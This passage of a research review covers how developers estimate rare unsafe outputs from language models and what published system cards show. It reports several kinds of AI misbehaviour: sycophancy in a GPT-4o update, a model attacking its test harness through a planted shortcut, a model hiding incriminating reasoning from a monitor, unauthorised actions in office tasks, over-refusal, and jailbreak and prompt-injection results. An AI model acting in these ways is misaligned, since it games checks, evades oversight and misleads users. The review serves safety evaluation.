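Angell and colleagues made the unsafe copy by altering the model's internal activity to suppress refusal. They kept the copy close to the original by blending the two models' predictions, or by letting the original take over after the first few words. This reduces the risk from answers like C, which the copy would almost never give. The method matched the estimates from plain counting while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. It also worked for sycophancy and invented facts, though they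 tested only 20 prompts for each. The reduction in samples was greater for sycophancy, the rarer of the two.

The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models. Angell and colleagues checked it against 10,000 ordinary samples, so its estimates of probabilities far below 1 in 10,000 remain largely unchecked.

Even precise estimates for 313 requests may poorly predict how a model responds when people phrase them differently. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated 1 in 8 million chance of answering a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. For the most harmful rewording, which asked for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances", the chance was 28%. Sampling more answers to the same wording can't reveal this variation,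 so a good test needs many wordings as well as many answers.

### Forecasting the worst prompts

Even a large test contains far fewer prompts than a model will receive in use. Each prompt has some chance of producing the bad behaviour, called its elicitation probability. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to use the highest of these probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest ones in use. The probabilities can be informative even if the model never misbehaves during the test, because one refused prompt may have had a much higher chance of producing the behaviour than another.

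The forecast works as follows:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and work out what fraction of prompts reaches each one. In a test of 1,000 prompts, about 1 in 1,000 reaches the highest score and 1 in 100 reaches the tenth highest.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that fraction against the score.
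5. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use, read off the score there and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the upper tail is nearly straight on this scale.

Suppose 1 prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If ψ follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The worst of 10,000 prompts should therefore have a probability of about 10^−2.7, or 1 in 460. The worst of 100,000 should have about 10^−1.8, or 1 in 60, which is a serious weakness in a model that looked almost perfectly safe on 1,000 prompts.

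Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all test sizes. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low in 72%.

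Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses every other way of giving the same instructions. A smaller test sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a revealing keyword. In that test, the forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

An error of up to a factor of ten may be acceptable for a warning, but it is too large for most comparisons of training data. Jones and colleagues made a similar comparison, using forecasts to predict which of two models would write the more dangerous prompts for a given budget. The forecasts were correct 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100. If targeted data halved the worst risk, this method would be unlikely to detect the change.

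The forecast also assumes that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same distribution. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show that the forecast can be too low when the test is too small to include a rare and dangerous kind of prompt, because the line then describes only the common kinds. They tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models, by a factor of about 60 in one example chosen to illustrate a large error. Random sampling can therefore miss rare, dangerous prompts in testing as well as in training.

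### Estimates from very small models

Some of these methods first appeared in simpler settings. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a random prompt would make a model produce a particular word or word fragment. They used tiny models with one to four layers and prompts made of random code, words or characters. The target outputs had probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which they measured by running about 4.3 billion prompts. They then tested how well each method could estimate these probabilities using only about 65,000 prompts.

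One approach was importance sampling, which searched for prompts that made the target more likely. The other split the model's final internal state into two parts and recombined parts from different prompts as though they were independent, which turned 65,000 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Both were more accurate than plain counting, and importance sampling was usually the better of the two. Wu and Hilton remained interested in the second approach because it doesn't require finding prompts that cause the failure, as importance sampling does, and such prompts may be very hard to find in a well-trained model.

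*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that needs no unsafe copy. The method takes an ordinary response, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It usually keeps the new version if it is closer to the rare behaviour, and otherwise usually goes back to the old one. Over many repetitions the responses drift towards the rare behaviour, and the method then corrects for this drift to work out how often the behaviour would normally occur. In its basic form it needs only the model's responses, so it could work on commercial models.

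Dorman and colleagues tested it on a small model that writes children's stories, estimating how often a story would be very hard to read. With about the same amount of generated text, the method could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower than plain counting could. But many of the extreme stories were gibberish, including one about a character named "Trurururu" in which the syllable "ru" repeated dozens of times. The readability formula counts letters, words and sentences, so it scored this as advanced prose. A search for rare failures will also find rare mistakes in the measuring tool, which for harmful answers is usually an AI judge.

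### When the judge fails more often than the model

Suppose a judge correctly flags a share r of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones. If the true unsafe-response rate is θ, the measured rate is

$$\text{measured rate} = r\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta)$$

Suppose 0.1% of answers are real failures (θ), and the judge catches 90% of them (r) but also wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers (f). The measured failure rate is then 0.19%. As Dobi and colleagues point out, about half of the apparent failures would be false alarms.

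The judge's error also makes improvements look smaller. If better data halved the true rate to 0.05%, the measured rate would fall by only about a quarter, from 0.19% to 0.145%. Detecting the improvement would take about 130,000 prompts per model, compared with 47,000 with a perfect judge.

Researchers can solve the equation for the true rate, a method known as the Rogan–Gladen correction:

$$\theta = \frac{\text{measured rate} - f}{r - f}$$

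But they have to know f very accurately. If people check 3,000 harmless answers and find that the judge flagged none of them, then by the rule of three, f could still be as high as 0.1%, which is as large as the rate they are trying to measure. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when r − f is small, as it is for a weak judge.

A judge can also miss most failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of customer-service-style transaction agents that recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns and reported a failure rate of 0% on one batch of conversations. That result alone puts no limit on the true rate. If the judge were known to catch 20% of individual failures, the upper bound given by the rule of three would rise from 3/n to 15/n, so a true rate of 15% would still be possible after 100 prompts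 with no failures reported.

False alarms are easier to deal with than misses. When failures are rare, the judge flags few answers, so people can check every one. In the example above, the judge would flag only about 190 of 100,000 answers. Finding the misses would mean reading the other 99,810, or at least a large sample of them.

This matters for the results on repeated sampling, because with 10,000 answers to each request, a judge that wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000 would make even a perfectly safe model appear to fail at least once on 63% of requests. Olmo-3-7B appeared to fail on only 17.9% of requests, so the judge can't have wrongly flagged many more than one in 50,000 of its refusals. For such errors alone to explain Llama-3.1-8B's 74.0%, the judge would have had to wrongly flag Llama's refusals about seven times as often as Olmo's. That is possible if the two models word their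 refusals differently, but real differences in safety seem more likely. Importance sampling wouldn't show which explanation is right, because it estimates how often the judge would flag an answer, mistakes included.

### Random and targeted data: the missing comparison

Nobody seems to have used these methods to compare models trained on random data with models trained on targeted data. Angell and colleagues compared finished models from different developers, which differ in far more than their safety data. The closest studies vary the training method rather than the data.

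Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, fine-tuned models on data that included harmful examples and tried to stop them from becoming less safe. Their method limits the share of safety examples on which the model gets noticeably worse, whereas most earlier methods limit the average decline. They tested it on 700 harmful prompts and looked at the worst-affected prompts as well as the average, but they didn't vary how the safety data was selected or estimate the probability of very rare failures. Schwarzer and Niekum trained models to make their worst failures easier to forecast. Their method also changes the goal of training but not how the data is chosen.

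The missing experiment looks feasible for small models. Taking 500 samples for each of the 313 StrongREJECT requests would require about 157,000 answers per model, compared with more than 3 million for the 10,000-sample test. A researcher would also have to measure false refusals and train several copies of the model on each kind of data, because random variation between training runs could easily exceed the effect of the data.

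The test prompts should also come from a different source than the targeted training data. Wu and Hilton note that importance sampling over prompts uses much the same search as adversarial training, and that protection against one search method often transfers poorly to another. If a developer used the same method to find dangerous prompts for both training and testing, the results would overstate how much the targeted data helped.

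## What deployed systems show

AI companies have used targeted safety data on a far larger scale than any of the experiments above. They find a failure, add training data aimed at it and release a new model. But they don't publish results for a second version trained on the same amount of randomly chosen data. Their reports can therefore show that a failure became less common after targeted training, but not that random data would have done worse. Most of the examples below come from OpenAI and may not be typical of other companies.

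### Llama 2's red-team rounds

While developing Llama 2-Chat in 2023, Meta asked a red team of testers to provoke unsafe answers, fed their findings back into training, and repeated the exercise. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the number of prompts that provoked an unsafe answer fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per tester per hour.

That is a bigger improvement than the doubling of search time that Ziegler and colleagues found with their injury classifier, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of the data, because Meta also refined its model in other ways between rounds. Its testers may also have run short of new ideas, and a model that had only become more cautious would have scored better too.

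### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. It started withdrawing the update four days later because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

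The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including fresher data, a new use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each rating applies to a single response, so it isn't a preference pair. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, which probably made the problem worse.

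Before release, automated tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests mostly covered malicious users, so they weren't designed to catch a model that was too agreeable with ordinary ones. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. The company released the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

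OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to the process. It also said it would block a release over hallucination, deception or personality problems, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trials looked good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it would change both its training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy.

This episode is a good argument for targeted tests, but it is weak evidence about targeted preference data for rare cases, because the sycophancy wasn't rare. OpenAI could see the problem after two days of ordinary use. Even if only 5% of responses had been clearly sycophantic, a random sample of 100 would have had a 99% chance of including at least one, so a reviewer who knew what to look for wouldn't have needed unusual prompts.

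The user trials seem to have failed because users liked some of the sycophantic answers, which may have raised the score. A win rate misses rare cases for a different reason, which is that they are too few to change it much. As with annotators who reward confident guesses, the labels needed fixing more than the choice of prompts did.

### Psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance

Conversations with people in acute distress are rare. In October 2025, OpenAI described an update to GPT-5 meant to improve its responses to signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and emotional dependence on ChatGPT. The table gives the main figures from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

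| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide or self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired responses in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall on hard conversations, rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Undesired responses in an automated test, before and after | 73%, 8% | 23%, 9% | 50%, 3% |

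The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o. The other reductions are relative to the version of GPT-5 from August 2025.

A random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about one with signs of psychosis or mania, five with signs of suicidal thoughts and three with signs of emotional reliance. These conversations still involve many people. OpenAI had reported 500 million weekly users that spring, and 0.15% of them would be 750,000.

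More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped with the work. Some wrote ideal responses to mental health prompts, which are demonstrations rather than preference pairs. Others rated responses from different models or advised on what a good response should contain. They reviewed more than 1,800 responses and agreed on whether a response was acceptable 71% to 77% of the time. If each clinician independently had the same chance of being right, that chance would be about 82% to 87%. Expert labels on rare cases can therefore be expensive and fairly noisy.

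The estimates from real use are the most relevant but are hard to interpret. OpenAI published the reductions without the underlying rates, so a fall of 65% could mean a drop from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. It also had to detect the conversations automatically, and false alarms can easily outnumber real cases when real cases are this rare.

### Tests made from earlier failures

Because the conversations are so rare, OpenAI also relied on deliberately difficult tests. It built them around cases its existing models did not yet handle well, which can exaggerate progress.

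Testing a new model on prompts chosen because the old model failed on them can exaggerate the improvement. If two equally good models each fail on 5% of prompts, and their failures are unrelated, the new one will fail on only about 50 of 1,000 prompts on which the old one reliably fails. It will therefore appear 95% better. Real models tend to fail on similar prompts, which makes the bias smaller. It could still help explain why undesired responses fell by 89% and 94% in the automated tests for psychosis and emotional reliance, but by only 65% and about 80% in real use.

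A system card is the safety report that a company publishes with a model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) allows a rough comparison because it includes scores for nine kinds of harmful content that weren't the focus of the update, such as hate and extremism. The median fall in unsafe responses across these nine was 26%. On two self-harm tests that OpenAI had used before the update, unsafe responses fell by 47% and 44%. That is some evidence that the targeted work helped beyond any general improvement in the model. But unsafe responses fell even more in two of the untargeted categories, by 58% for sexual exploitation and 56% for sexual content involving minors.

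None of this compares targeted data with random data. The addendum also reports no score for false refusals, so it doesn't show whether the model became overcautious with people who were merely sad. On a test of 4,000 factual questions, the share with invented answers rose slightly, from 49% to 52%.

A request that is harmless by itself can be alarming after something the user said an hour or a week earlier. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes new training for such cases, together with "safety summaries", short notes that carry a warning sign from one conversation to later ones. On difficult tests involving single long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. On tests across several conversations, the gains with GPT-5.5 Instant were 39% and 52%, respectively.

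In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses written with and without the summaries, as expected when an improvement affects so few conversations. But the model receives the summaries during use, so at least some of the gain may not come from training data.

### Harmful-answer rates in current models

OpenAI now builds its main safety tests from difficult real conversations because recent models scored almost perfectly on its older tests. The table shows the share of these conversations in which each model produced a disallowed answer, according to OpenAI's August system card, *GPT-5.6* (2026). OpenAI ran the tests without the separate filters that protect the finished product.

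| Type of content | GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 8.7% | 4.1% | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 4.3% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Extremism | 7.5% | 5.7% | 5.7% | 9.4% |
| Hate | 0% | 0% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Self-harm | 15.6% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 6.6% |
| Gore | 39.6% | 20.3% | 17.3% | 23.5% |
| Sexual content | 16.4% | 1.1% | 3.0% | 8.6% |
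| Sexual content involving minors | 17.1% | 0.9% | 6.1% | 7.8% |

These rates are far higher than in normal use, and Williams and colleagues' results suggest that the differences between models may not hold there.

Some of the tests also seem small. The extremism scores are consistent with three, four or five failures in 53 conversations, in which case the apparent rise from June to August amounts to only two more failures. OpenAI found statistically significant differences between the June update and GPT-5.6 Sol only for gore and sexual content.

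Progress in one version doesn't always carry over to the next. Failures on sexual content involving minors fell from 17.1% to 0.9% in May, then rose to 7.8% by August. For self-harm, a harder test has another model play a distressed user over a long conversation. The share of messages that broke OpenAI's rules on that test fell to 3.3% with the June update, then rose to 9.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI did not see such an increase in its online trial with real users, but the trial could have missed one if it was too small. By the 2025 estimate, a million messages would include about 500 with signs of suicidal thoughts. If the model responded badly to 1% of those, there would be five failures, and a doubling to ten could easily be due to chance.

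The August card also mentions additional safety data aimed at stopping the model from engaging in romantic roleplay with teenagers, encouraging dangerous challenges or presenting itself as a substitute for real relationships. Compared with the June update, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unsafe responses fell from 27.5% to 13.5% on a test of age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges, but rose from 6.3% to 7.9% on emotional reliance. OpenAI says the differences are not statistically significant, and the earlier models may have had some of the same data.

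The results on factual errors are more convincing. One test uses conversations where users had reported an earlier model's mistake, so it could exaggerate progress in the way described above. But GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on those conversations, on difficult medical, legal and financial questions, and on a broader set of fact-heavy prompts from real use. The gain was about as large on the broader set, so the choice of old failures probably doesn't explain it. This supports a real improvement in accuracy, whatever caused it.

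### Finding and fixing a failure before release

The release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 shows how quickly a company can respond to a specific failure. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received early access on October 26 and described its tests in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). An early version rarely refused requests for help evading screening when the separate biological filters were switched off, although earlier OpenAI models had refused them under similar conditions.

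SecureBio reported the problem on October 30 and received updated versions on November 6. The updated version without filters refused every request on the same test. Versions with all the product's safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the weakness in the model.

Mowshowitz recounts in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that OpenAI also found its new models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and adjusted how readily they refuse high-risk requests. Such an adjustment may only make a model more cautious, so a perfect score after a known failure is most informative alongside results on new high-risk requests and on harmless requests that resemble them.

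### Attacks unlike the training data

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes some tests of this kind for the model released in September. OpenAI trained the model to resist attacks generated by an automated attacker called GPT-Red. In a jailbreak test, half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training. Another test used attackers that adapt over several turns and differ considerably from those in training. GPT-6 Astra improved on earlier models in both tests.

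Its results on prompt injection suggest that the gains may be smaller against unfamiliar attacks. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in something the model reads, such as a web page, and meant to make it act against the user's wishes. On OpenAI's own GPT-Red test, the failure rate fell from 3.77% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21%, an 18-fold reduction. On a set of 1,810 attacks from an outside company, Gray Swan, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, about a threefold reduction. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but one would expect a gap in this direction if protection works best against attacks like those in training.

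Other results count against the idea that each failure needs its own data. In one test, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted a shortcut that required attacking the system running the test. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that system in 55.4% of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI says it didn't build training exercises to match this trap, although it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. If so, GPT-6 Astra may have generalised from those tasks. However, OpenAI made many other changes between the two models, from the mix of pretraining data to how it graded answers in reinforcement learning.

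OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, which received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This test avoids the bias that comes from choosing old failures. But the judge looked for misbehaviour in the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information there. Some of the drop could therefore come from failures that the judge no longer caught.

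OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely to ordinary harmful requests than its predecessors and refuses fewer harmless ones. Greater caution alone can't explain both improvements. Better data could explain them, but so could a more capable model, since Meta found with Llama 3 that larger models were better at balancing safety with answering harmless requests.

### Rules, filters and instructions

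Companies often change the product along with the model. Before the October 2025 update, OpenAI had announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that ChatGPT would pass sensitive conversations to reasoning models. By the update, it had also revised its written rules for model behaviour, expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks. For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI credits the 65% reduction seen in real use to the improved model and additional safeguards together.

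What counts as a safe answer has also changed. In the original GPT-5 system card, OpenAI says it moved away from training models to either help fully or refuse outright, because refusal training can be brittle when a prompt obscures the user's purpose. The newer approach, called safe completion, lets a model help with the harmless part of a request. Changing the desired answer can affect both harmful answers and false refusals, even when the prompts stay the same.

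Filters can have a large effect without any retraining. OpenAI reports in its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 that the model's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. They also hinder some harmless users, who can retry their prompts with a less capable model.

OpenAI did measure the effect of one such change separately. It gave its models office tasks, such as handling email and making purchases, in which they could do something the user hadn't authorised. It ran the tasks with and without a written policy on when to stop and ask for approval.

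| Model | Harmful or unauthorised outcomes without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The instructions alone more than halved the older model's failure rate. If OpenAI had released them together with new training data and tested only the combination, it could easily have credited the data with an improvement that came from the instructions.
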